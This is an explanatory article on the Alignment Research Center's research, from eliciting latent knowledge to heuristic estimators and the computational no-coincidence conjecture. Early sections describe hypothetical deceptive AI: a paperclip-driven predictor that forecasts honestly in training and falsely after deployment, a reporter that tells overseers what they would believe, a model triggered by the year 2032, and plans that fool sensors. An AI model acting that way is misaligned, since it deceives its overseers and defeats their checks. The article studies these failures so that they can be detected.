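# The Alignment Research Center's theory of heuristic explanations as a bet against short AI timelines

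## What ARC is and the problem it set out to solve

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, that studies the mathematics of why neural networks behave as they do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes the rules the program ends up following, and in the large networks behind today's AI systems, nobody can find those rules by reading the weights. ARC's mission is to align future AI systems with human interests. To do this, it is currently looking for formal explanations of what a network does, which an algorithm could use even if no person could understand them.

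Paul Christiano founded ARC in April 2021. According to his own biography, he had previously run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and earned a doctorate in statistical learning theory at UC Berkeley. Christiano (2021) described ARC in *Announcing the alignment research center* as a non-profit for "intent alignment research".

ARC also once housed ARC Evals, a group that tested the most advanced existing models for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes ran it, with Christiano as an adviser. The group, now called METR, has described the project as largely siloed from the rest of ARC at the time. In September 2023 METR announced that it would leave ARC, and that December it became an independent non-profit. Older accounts of ARC testing a company's model usually refer to Barnes's group. The theorists, who kept the ARC name, instead wanted a way to know what a model would do in situations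 nobody had tested.

Christiano later left to become technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jacob Hilton led ARC while he was away. Hilton had worked at OpenAI on training models from human feedback and holds a doctorate in set theory, according to *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. ARC lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano and Hilton, and one person in operations. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, by a visitor with a background in statistical physics who spent two weeks there in late 2025, compares it to a university computer science lab, where people spend most of the day arguing at a whiteboard about combinatorics problems.

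### The diamond in the vault

Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it. A medical program that tries to cure a patient but picks the wrong drug lacks competence. If the program instead tries to make the patient look satisfied, and would give a sedative if that worked, it is misaligned, and making it more capable makes the problem worse. ARC expects today's training methods to produce severe misalignment if developers scale them up far enough.

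In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem the form that has shaped ARC's work since. They imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has too many locks, sensors and moving parts for a person to operate well, so the owner hands the controls to an AI system. The system contains a predictor, a network that forecasts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. A search procedure then tries many action sequences and picks one whose forecast footage people would rate highly, which in practice means footage showing a diamond.

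In some of those action sequences, the camera shows a diamond although the real one has been stolen. A thief might swap in a fake between two frames of video, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the old scene. The search scores only the footage, which looks perfect in these cases. Adding cameras helps only until the system finds a plan that gets around those too, and Christiano and his co-authors thought it was bad for the owner to need ever more sensors to guard against the owner's own security system.

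However, the predictor can correctly forecast what a tampered camera will show only if it has worked out, somewhere in its internal calculations, that the tampering takes place. The network therefore contains information that its output does not reveal. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in this sense, including when its overseers could not check the answer. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors have since formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, information and goals affect one another.

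The owner could attach a second output to the predictor, a "reporter", and train it to answer questions about easy cases, in which people are sure where the diamond is. But two very different reporters would pass that training. The direct translator puts the predictor's internal picture of the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as the answer. The two agree on every easy case, so they get the same training score. If the human labellers make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake. The owner needs the reporter for the hard cases, such as a theft that the footage doesn't show. There, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator reports a safe diamond.

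A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal, which it will act on later. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates this with a video predictor whose real goal is to have as many paperclips in the world as possible. The same calculations lead it to forecast accurately in training, where inaccurate forecasts would get it replaced, and to give false forecasts after deployment, at the moment when these would help a robot rebellion and so increase paperclip production. The predictor in the vault, by contrast, always forecasts the footage accurately. In both examples, the difficulty is that a safe mechanism and a dangerous one produce the same behaviour on every case anyone has checked.

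### Why more testing does not settle it

The usual way to estimate how often a machine fails is to run it many times and count the failures, which ARC calls sampling. Suppose a developer runs a model 10,000 times on typical inputs and sees no catastrophic output. If the true failure rate is one in a trillion, this result is almost certain. If the rate is one in 100,000, the probability of this result is still (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. The test therefore barely helps distinguish the two rates. Someone who thought them equally likely beforehand should now put about 52% on the lower rate and 48% on the higher one.

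At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 failures daily, while one in a trillion means one failure every two or three years. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, start from the premise that models receive billions of queries a day, so even rare worst-case behaviour will occur. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 runs with no failures, or three times the denominator. For one in a trillion, the tester needs about three trillion. Each output must also be judged, which for a very capable model might take a committee of other AI systems. The visitor to ARC in late 2025 supposed that such testing could establish a rate of about one in a million, but that a widely used and powerful system might need something like 1 in 10^30.

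Besides testing models on random inputs, developers use adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train the misbehaviour away. This is an improvement, but it can only correct failures that the search finds. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* singles out deceptive alignment as an especially dangerous case in which the search might fail. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A failure like that may be extremely rare among test inputs and then become common overnight, so even a tiny failure rate in testing can matter a great deal.

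ARC's alternative is to work out the rate from the structure of the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a deliberately simple example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If someone who understands the network can see that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three rates to get a catastrophe rate of 1 in 10^18. Measuring that rate by brute sampling would take around 10^18 runs, while measuring each condition separately would take about three million in total.

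The estimate in this example depends on the three conditions being independent. If a hidden trigger switched on all three together, the true rate could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate, and the three million runs would look exactly the same. The method needs fewer runs than sampling only because it uses an understanding of the network. ARC calls this kind of estimate mechanistic. It is only as good as the account of the network behind it, while sampling needs no such account and assumes only that unseen cases resemble the cases already checked.

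### Working from the worst case

ARC looked for a solution using an unusual method, which Christiano had described in his essay *My research methodology*. The essay is about avoiding "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Christiano proposes an algorithm, then tries to think of any plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. If he finds one, he drops or repairs the algorithm, even if he thinks the story is unlikely.

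The ELK report treats this as a game between a builder, who proposes a training scheme, and a breaker, who looks for a case that defeats it. In the vault example, after the breaker has produced the human simulator, the builder suggests getting better data by having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool a colleague who watches the footage, and label the result from the operator's own knowledge. A reporter that imitates the colleague will then get answers wrong in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as well as possible using human concepts. It spots any trick a human operator could devise but misses tricks that depend on physics no human understands. The builder then brings in AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that gradient descent, the process of small automatic corrections that trains a network, may acquire knowledge with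 far less computation than anything resembling science, so teaching people what the vault's system has learned could take much more computing than training the system took.

That last reply counts as a win for the breaker only because ARC insists on a low alignment tax, which is the extra cost of building a safe system compared with an unsafe one of the same ability. It wants the tax to be low because it thinks that if the unsafe method works well, someone will have a strong incentive to use it.

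Part of the case for this method is timing. Christiano and colleagues feared that a technique that works for AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. A technique with no known failure case, at any scale, would not carry that risk. The method is also fast, since a researcher can rule out most ideas on paper without training anything. But the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that it may completely miss strategies that exploit some important structure in realistic models. A scheme rejected because of an exotic counterexample might have worked well on every network that anyone was going to build. If very capable AI is only a few years off, rejecting such a scheme would be a serious mistake.

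The standard for a counterexample is also loose, which makes the breaker's job easy. When Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to act on, Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". In *My research methodology* Christiano guessed that he had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story, and he expected to end up with convincing arguments rather than a literal proof of safety. He also gave about even odds that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only experimental work mattered.

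In the ELK report, Christiano and his co-authors were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be well on the way to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what made it so difficult. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to try, reported that ARC had found a counterexample to every training strategy it had thought of so far. By the time it published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the ELK report. It kept an idea that applies to both the vault and the paperclip model: if an algorithm had an explanation of why a network behaves well on the cases people have checked, it could detect when good behaviour had a different cause.

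The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now hopes that a second process can build an explanation of a network while training builds the network. An algorithm would use the explanation to predict what the network will do on untested inputs, including how often it will do something disastrous. Developers would then add that prediction to the training objective, so that training reduces both the predicted and the observed rate of disaster. Each step depends on the one before it, and nobody has shown that any of them works for a large trained network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by ARC researcher Mike Winer, lists the ingredients still missing. Even if each step would probably work, the whole plan could easily fail, since four independent steps that each have a two-in-three chance of working will all work about one time in five. Christiano puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious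 goals in time at around 10%. The first step is hard because before anyone can search for an explanation of a network, someone has to say precisely what would count as one.

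## Heuristic arguments and the attempt to make them formal

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they cannot work out exactly. The standard example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The prime number theorem implies that a random number up to a large N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. Working out how often x and x + 2 are both prime is far harder. The usual shortcut is to treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln N)², or about N/(ln N)² twin pairs below N.

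The shortcut relies on the presumption of independence. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) write in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that someone who can estimate the probabilities of two events but knows nothing about how they are related should multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen, and revise the result on noticing a connection. They point to a 2012 blog post in which the mathematician Terence Tao set out much the same rule.

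Near 10,000 the natural logarithm is about 9.2, so roughly one number in nine is prime and roughly one in 85 should begin a twin pair. This predicts about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are actually four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. The estimate is too low partly by bad luck, even though nothing about the primes is random, and partly because it ignores some connections between x being prime and x + 2 being prime. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But if 3 does not divide x, it divides x + 2 half the time instead of a third of the time, which lowers the chance. After similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on, the estimate for large N is about 30% higher than N/(ln N)².

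A connection can also make an estimate completely wrong. The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. The probability of 1 accounted for bad luck but not for the chance that someone had overlooked a connection.

Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, is a subtler case. For fourth powers, the presumption of independence gives about a 2.8% chance that a solution exists. For cubes, it implies that solutions almost certainly exist but are rare, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The real reason is that an algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and careful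 analysis shows that every large solution must arise in this way from a smaller one. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 1 to 0, and it is much easier than a proof of the full theorem.

Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and judged that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against giving this number much weight, because without a formal standard for a good argument they couldn't rule out their own bias. In their paper, they tried to find such a standard.

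### From checking proofs to weighing arguments

Logicians made proof precise by defining a language for proofs and a program that checks them. The program takes a statement and a purported proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". The 2022 paper proposes a similar program for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. In ARC's later notation, G(Y | π) is the estimator's best guess at a quantity Y given an argument π, where G stands for "guesser".

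The estimator always returns a number, even without any arguments, and that number may change as arguments are added. It therefore has to accept a set of arguments and combine them, whereas a proof checker can wait for a single valid proof that settles the question. If Alice gives a reason to think a quantity is large and Bob gives a reason to think it is small, the estimate should reflect both. The estimator does not look for arguments itself, so its estimates are only as good as the arguments that people or other programs supply.

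Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a reasonable estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimates add up, so its guess for X + Y equals its guess for X plus its guess for Y.
- It respects proofs. Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, it never again returns a negative estimate for it, whatever other arguments it receives.
- It ignores irrelevant arguments.
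- The order of the arguments, and any repetition of them, makes no difference.
- It multiplies by default when no argument connects two quantities.

They gave an example of an estimator without these properties, which always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values anyone has proved possible. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nothing else is known about them. Exactly one of the four combinations must occur, so their probabilities should total 1. The midpoint rule gives each combination a probability of one half, for a total of 2. In 2022, the three authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and finding one was the first of their open problems.

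They did not require each new argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, though this might seem essential, because even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimator starts with a guess of 0 for their sum. A proof that A is +1 raises the guess to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead can make the estimate far worse. Letting two opponents take turns choosing arguments does not always help, because for some sums that converge to a finite value, the opponent arguing for a larger value can push the estimate up forever.

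ARC is willing to give up the certainty of proof because it expects proofs about large neural networks to be out of reach. A proof has to allow for the worst case of every interaction between parts of a network, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* draws on work by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others, who trained a small network on a simple task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The proof that checked every input gave the tightest bound but was very long, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds. ARC then wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network that estimated the interactions instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the network's true accuracy but, unlike the proofs, did not guarantee a minimum accuracy.

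### A circuit small enough to check by hand

A small circuit shows what these estimators do. Its inputs are three random bits, a, b and c, each equal to 1 half the time. One gate outputs 1 if a and b are both 1, another outputs 1 if a and c are both 1, and a final gate outputs 1 if both of those gates do. The estimator's task is to estimate how often the final gate outputs 1.

The simplest method, mean propagation, works through the circuit one gate at a time and keeps a single number for each gate, its estimated average. The inputs have an average of 1/2. An AND gate multiplies its two inputs, so under the presumption of independence its estimated average is the product of their averages. The two middle gates therefore get 1/4 each, which is correct, and the final gate gets 1/16. The correct average for the final gate is 1/8, because it outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. Mean propagation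 is off by a factor of two because both middle gates use the bit a.

An argument π that accounts for the shared input a corrects the estimate. When a is 0, neither gate outputs 1. When a is 1, which happens half the time, each gate independently outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so both output 1 with probability 1/4. The overall probability that both output 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The estimate is G(Y) = 1/16 without the argument and G(Y | π) = 1/8 with it. Christiano and colleagues worked through a similar circuit with two gates that share an input, where mean propagation gives 30/64 and the true value is 16/64.

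Covariance propagation makes this kind of correction automatically. As well as an average for each gate, it keeps a covariance for each pair of gates. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is zero if they are independent. In this circuit, the calculation has four steps:

1. The covariance of a with itself is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4.
2. The gate (a AND b) depends on a through a factor b whose average is 1/2, so its covariance with a is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.
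3. By the same reasoning, the covariance between the two middle gates is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16.
4. The average of the final gate is the product of the two averages plus this covariance, or 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8.

Tracking the covariance of every pair of gates takes more computing, since a circuit with a million gates has about half a trillion pairs. A sparse version of the method reduces the work. In this version, the argument π is a list of the pairs worth tracking, and the algorithm treats every other covariance as zero. The small circuit needs three entries: a with itself, a with (a AND b), and the two middle gates with each other. If any of these is missing, the estimate falls back to 1/16.

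Covariance propagation can miss connections among three or more gates. Suppose three gates test whether a differs from b, whether b differs from c, and whether a differs from c. Any two of these gates are independent, so all the covariances between them are zero, and covariance propagation estimates that all three output 1 with probability 1/8. The true probability is 0, because three bits that can only be 0 or 1 cannot all be different. Catching this takes a third-order cumulant, a statistic that measures how three gates behave together. Tracking higher-order cumulants can in principle catch connections among any number of gates, but the computation required grows rapidly with that number.

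### Negative squares

The sparse version can also produce impossible estimates, which is a more serious flaw than missing a connection. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the argument includes a covariance of 0.9 between X and Y and 0.9 between Y and Z, but none between X and Z. The algorithm treats the missing covariance as zero. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can never be negative. The method therefore fails to respect proofs, the only one of the six properties it doesn't satisfy.

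This example has a good repair. Since X and Z are each closely tied to Y, the natural guess for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. But when the missing information concerns larger groups of variables, Christiano and colleagues did not know how to do the same without exponentially more computation. They also rejected simply replacing every negative estimate with zero, because this would discard the information used to make the estimate, and the estimates would no longer sum correctly.

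The evidence for these methods was also mostly informal in 2022. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote that covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable answers than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and that tracking higher statistics helped further. But they published no experiments, and they noted that it was easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation did worse than no method at all.

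### Measuring how much an explanation explains

An estimator accepts any valid argument, including useless ones. For example, one can always explain a circuit's output by listing what it does on every possible input. Christiano and colleagues considered such a list a valid but bad explanation, since each line is as unexplained as the original fact. They suggested scoring an explanation by how likely it makes the fact, minus a penalty for its length. ARC later developed this idea into surprise accounting.

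Surprise accounting scores an explanation by adding the surprise in the explanation itself, roughly the number of yes-or-no facts it contains, to the surprise that remains once someone has the explanation. A lower total means a better explanation. Both amounts are measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side.

The Alignment Research Center illustrated this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has 8 inputs, and so 256 possible input combinations. The circuit looks random, but it always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is as surprising as a coin landing on heads, for a total surprise of 256 bits. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR, which would output TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. That fact takes one bit to state and reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415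 bits.

| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Stating the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and saves only slightly more than that, so it is hardly worth pointing out on its own. Stating the pattern of AND and OR gates takes another 7 bits, and together the two patterns show that the bottom half of the circuit is the opposite of the top half. One half must therefore be TRUE, which leaves nothing to explain. The circuit's designer filled in the top half at random, then copied and negated it, so there was probably no shorter explanation to find.

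A good explanation here is also a proof, but surprise accounting doesn't require explanations to be proofs. For a circuit that scrambles its input as thoroughly as a cryptographic hash function, the best explanation might be to treat the output as random. Because surprise is measured in bits, an algorithm can also search for explanations by adjusting one until its total surprise is as low as possible.

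However, the score depends on what the explainer assumes. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes one bit only because the example assumes that every gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If it assumed sixteen equally likely kinds of gate, the same statement would take four bits. ARC has acknowledged that the choice of starting assumptions is arbitrary and an obstacle to a formal theory. The choice makes little difference to which explanation scores best in a circuit this simple, but nobody has shown how to make it for a large trained network.

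### Errors an estimator should not foresee

Two years after the first paper, ARC tried to narrow down what counts as a reasonable estimator. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) added the requirement that "a heuristic estimator ought not to be able to predict its own errors". Its running example is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no calculation, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its best guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The digit for √102 is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. After all twenty digits, the estimate is the true answer, 78.

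Before seeing any digits, an estimator should not expect these revisions to go up or down on average. If it expected the first digit to raise its estimate to 91, it should already be guessing 91. Christiano and his co-authors call the formal version of this rule iterated estimation:

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′), where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a subset of Π.

In words, the estimator's guess about what it would conclude from all the arguments equals its conclusion from the ones it has. The name comes from the law of iterated expectations in probability theory, which is the same rule for averages. A second rule, error orthogonality, extends this to other quantities. The estimator's error on Y should be uncorrelated with its estimate of any other quantity X that uses only arguments it already has. If they were correlated, the estimator could improve its guess for Y by adding a multiple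 of its guess for X.

Both rules concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, which causes two problems. A programmer could satisfy iterated estimation by adding a special case that ignores the extra arguments and returns the current guess whenever the question contains G itself. The estimator would then obey the rule without being any better at estimating. The rules also offer little guidance for designing an estimator, since even the simplest equation they imply includes the estimator's own code.

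The researchers therefore tried an external test called accuracy. They asked whether the estimator's errors averaged zero over a large collection of similar problems and were uncorrelated with simple predictors of the answer. This avoids the self-reference of asking whether the estimator could foresee its own errors, but the test ran into trouble on two ordinary problems.

One task was to estimate the average product of several related bell-curve variables by combining partial estimates that each leave out some terms of a long sum. Finding the exact weighted combination is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. An approximate version was feasible only under extra assumptions.

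The other problem concerned the permanent of a grid of numbers. To compute it, choose one entry from each row and column, multiply the chosen entries together, and add up the results for every possible choice. Three rough estimates were available, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. Combining them by statistical regression passed the accuracy test. But on a three-by-three grid containing a single 1 and eight 0s, the combined estimate is negative, which is impossible for the permanent of a grid with no negative entries. A natural alternative for grids with no negative entries multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the grand-total estimate. It never gives a negative answer for these grids, but it fails the accuracy test.

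Christiano and colleagues gave up on accuracy as a substitute for their original rules. Their main objection was that accuracy depends on which collection of problems one averages over, and the theory doesn't determine which collection is right. They still believed that a good estimator, if one exists, should satisfy some formal version of the principle, but they had no version they were happy with. Their work was useful because it ruled out an attractive definition, but two years after proposing heuristic estimators, ARC still could not say precisely what a good one was.

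### What remains of the original aim

David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote after leaving that he found the prospect of formalising all of mathematics' heuristic arguments "truly frightening". Mathematicians have long relied on such arguments, but nobody has created a formal language for them as logicians did for proofs. Matolcsi thought that creating one would be a revolutionary achievement, and that ARC's attempts, including the 2022 paper, hadn't gotten very far. He also reported that ARC had made the project a lower priority.

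The long history is weaker evidence than it seems, because few people had tried to formalise heuristic arguments. Christiano and colleagues found very little earlier work on the problem, and none that did what they wanted. ARC also doesn't need a method that works for all of mathematics. A neural network is a finite calculation made of additions, multiplications and a few simple functions, while a conjecture about primes concerns infinitely many numbers. For this reason, the 2022 paper proposed starting with circuits, much as logicians can study statements built from "and", "or" and "not" before statements about all numbers. But Matolcsi's doubt still has some force for finite calculations, since the negative squares and the trouble with combining estimates both arose in them.

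By the end of the 2024 paper, ARC was turning towards activation modelling, in which an explanation is a statistical model of the values inside a network as it runs. ARC then replaced its search for a perfect set of rules with a more practical test, the matching sampling principle, under which an estimate given good advice must be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing. After returning to ARC, Christiano described a family of estimators, each with a fixed computing budget, in place of the single estimator of 2022. For a network with random weights, the explanation π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, he hopes for an explanation of about a trillion parameters that would be enough to answer typical questions about the network using the estimator.

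ARC has kept the presumption of independence and the idea of advice but has set aside, at least for now, the goal of a single estimator for arguments from every part of mathematics. This makes the problem smaller and lets researchers test an estimator without first agreeing on what a reasonable one would be. The approach still works only if a trained network has an explanation of manageable size and an algorithm can find it.

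## Whether explanations exist and whether they can be found

ARC's programme rests on two claims. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation takes little more work than finding the regularity did. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) called the first claim a philosophically bold bet that is very likely to succeed. He thought the second was a much riskier bet, and put its chances at less than even.

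Testing GPT-5.6, a language model made by OpenAI, on simple maths problems shows how many it solves, but nobody can work out that number by analysing the model's weights. Christiano argued, however, that people have eventually understood essentially every surprising result of a computational experiment in mathematics and physics well enough to predict it. He expects neural networks to differ from those computations in size but not in kind.

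### Reasons behind coincidences

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2023) proposed a "no-coincidence principle" to explain why mathematicians feel sure of statements that nobody has proved. It holds that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that the digit 3 makes up a tenth of the digits of π. Under this principle, if it made up 11% of them, there would have to be a reason. Mathematicians have computed a huge number of digits without seeing any bias, and cannot imagine what would cause one, so they conclude that there isn't one.

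Some apparent coincidences have an explanation. For example, e^(π√163) is within a trillionth of a whole number because 163 has a special property in number theory.

Some coincidences don't need an explanation. Gowers took five digits from the middle of 2^1200, added them to a million and got 1,006,441, which is prime, although only about 7% of numbers that size are. Hilton has suggested judging a coincidence by how long it takes to describe. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit descriptions, so if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. Coincidences need an explanation only when they happen much more often than you would expect by chance.

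Gowers applied the same reasoning to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the primes are distributed. A counterexample would need a strange reason that had not appeared in the computed evidence, so he gave the hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reported that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic had proved it using the company's model, Claude. Gowers was right, but one correct prediction is weak evidence for the principle, and a result about primes does not settle whether the principle holds for circuits or neural networks.

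Former ARC researcher David Matolcsi doubts the principle but doesn't find it wholly implausible. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he wrote that he and his colleagues had looked at many famous theorems and conjectures, and could nearly always find a heuristic reason why the statement should be true, about as simple as the statement itself. The exception that worried him most was the Hadamard conjecture, which states that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it.

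The presumption of independence even gives the wrong prediction here. Two random rows of length 20 agree in exactly half their places about 18% of the time. A 20-by-20 grid has 190 pairs of rows and 2^400 possible fillings, so if the pairs were independent, the expected number of successful grids would be about 10^−23. But such grids do exist, and for size 20 a construction based on the prime 19 explains why. An explanation of the conjecture would have to cover every size. Matolcsi concluded that ARC was committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found, which he called an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda.

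### A precise version for circuits

The words "outrageous" and "reason" are too vague for anyone to prove or refute the principle. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, Eric Neyman (2025) proposed a formal version about reversible circuits. A reversible circuit gives a different output for every input. Neyman's circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. A circuit C has the property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

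The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a verification algorithm V which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, and which runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. V must meet two conditions:

- For every circuit C with property P, there is an advice string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
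- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

A circuit that behaved like a random shuffle of its inputs would almost never have property P. If n is 20, the circuit has 60 wires, and about a trillion inputs (2^40) end in 20 zeros. Each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance (2^−20) of producing an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so about a million of them should. The chance that none do is e^(−2^20), or roughly 1 in 10^455,000.

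Some circuits have property P anyway. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has it, because it turns final zeros into final ones. Neyman suggested building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, where each gate shuffles the eight possible values of three bits in one of 40,320 ways. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so not even one should have a property with odds of 1 in 10^455,000 by chance. A circuit with property P should therefore have some structure that explains why, and the conjecture is that a reasonably short π can identify that structure.

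Neyman's failed attempts help explain the conditions. He first considered ordinary circuits with a single output bit, and the property of always outputting 1. But many sufficiently deep random circuits of this kind give the same output for every input, so this property isn't surprising. The verifier could also ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1. Neyman then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property of never outputting all zeros. Sampling could fail to check this property, but the circuits still didn't behave like random functions.

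Reversible circuits seem to solve that problem. Researchers conjecture that no fast test can distinguish a random reversible circuit of modest depth from a truly random shuffle. With 3n bits, sampling is impractical because only about one in 2^n of the relevant inputs breaks property P in a typical circuit. When n is 100, a verifier would need around 10^30 runs to find one. The limits on the length of π and the running time of V prevent an explanation from listing what the circuit does on every input.

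The 99% allows V to make mistakes. If it were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Roughly, NP = coNP says that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Some mistakes are also unavoidable. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. On average, one setting of the scrambled bits should break property P, so the property holds for about 37% (1/e) of such circuits, which differ from the rest only by chance. Because V must accept every circuit that has the property, it has to accept the unchanged first n bits as a good enough reason, even for circuits where the property fails.

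The exact figure of 99% may not matter much. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

There is little evidence for the conjecture. Neyman has reported experiments in which small circuits with property P had a structure that made it obvious why they had the property. Small circuits have little room for a complicated reason, so these experiments are weak evidence about large ones. Neyman also thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out the extremely unlikely possibility that some circuit has the property by chance.

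ARC would probably learn more from a refutation of the conjecture than from a confirmation. The conjecture could be true for an unsatisfying reason, such as V meeting both conditions without pointing to any structure in the circuit. Neyman thought this more likely than the conjecture being false for an unsatisfying reason. If the conjecture were false, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable and look for a new research direction.

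### A baseline for neural networks

Circuits made of random gates are very different from neural networks, so Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, asked when a neural network with random weights behaves like a random function. The answer depends on the activation function, which each neuron applies to its input. In a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. Tanh, an S-shaped curve symmetric around zero, meets this condition. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages about 0.4, so it meets the condition only after that average is subtracted.

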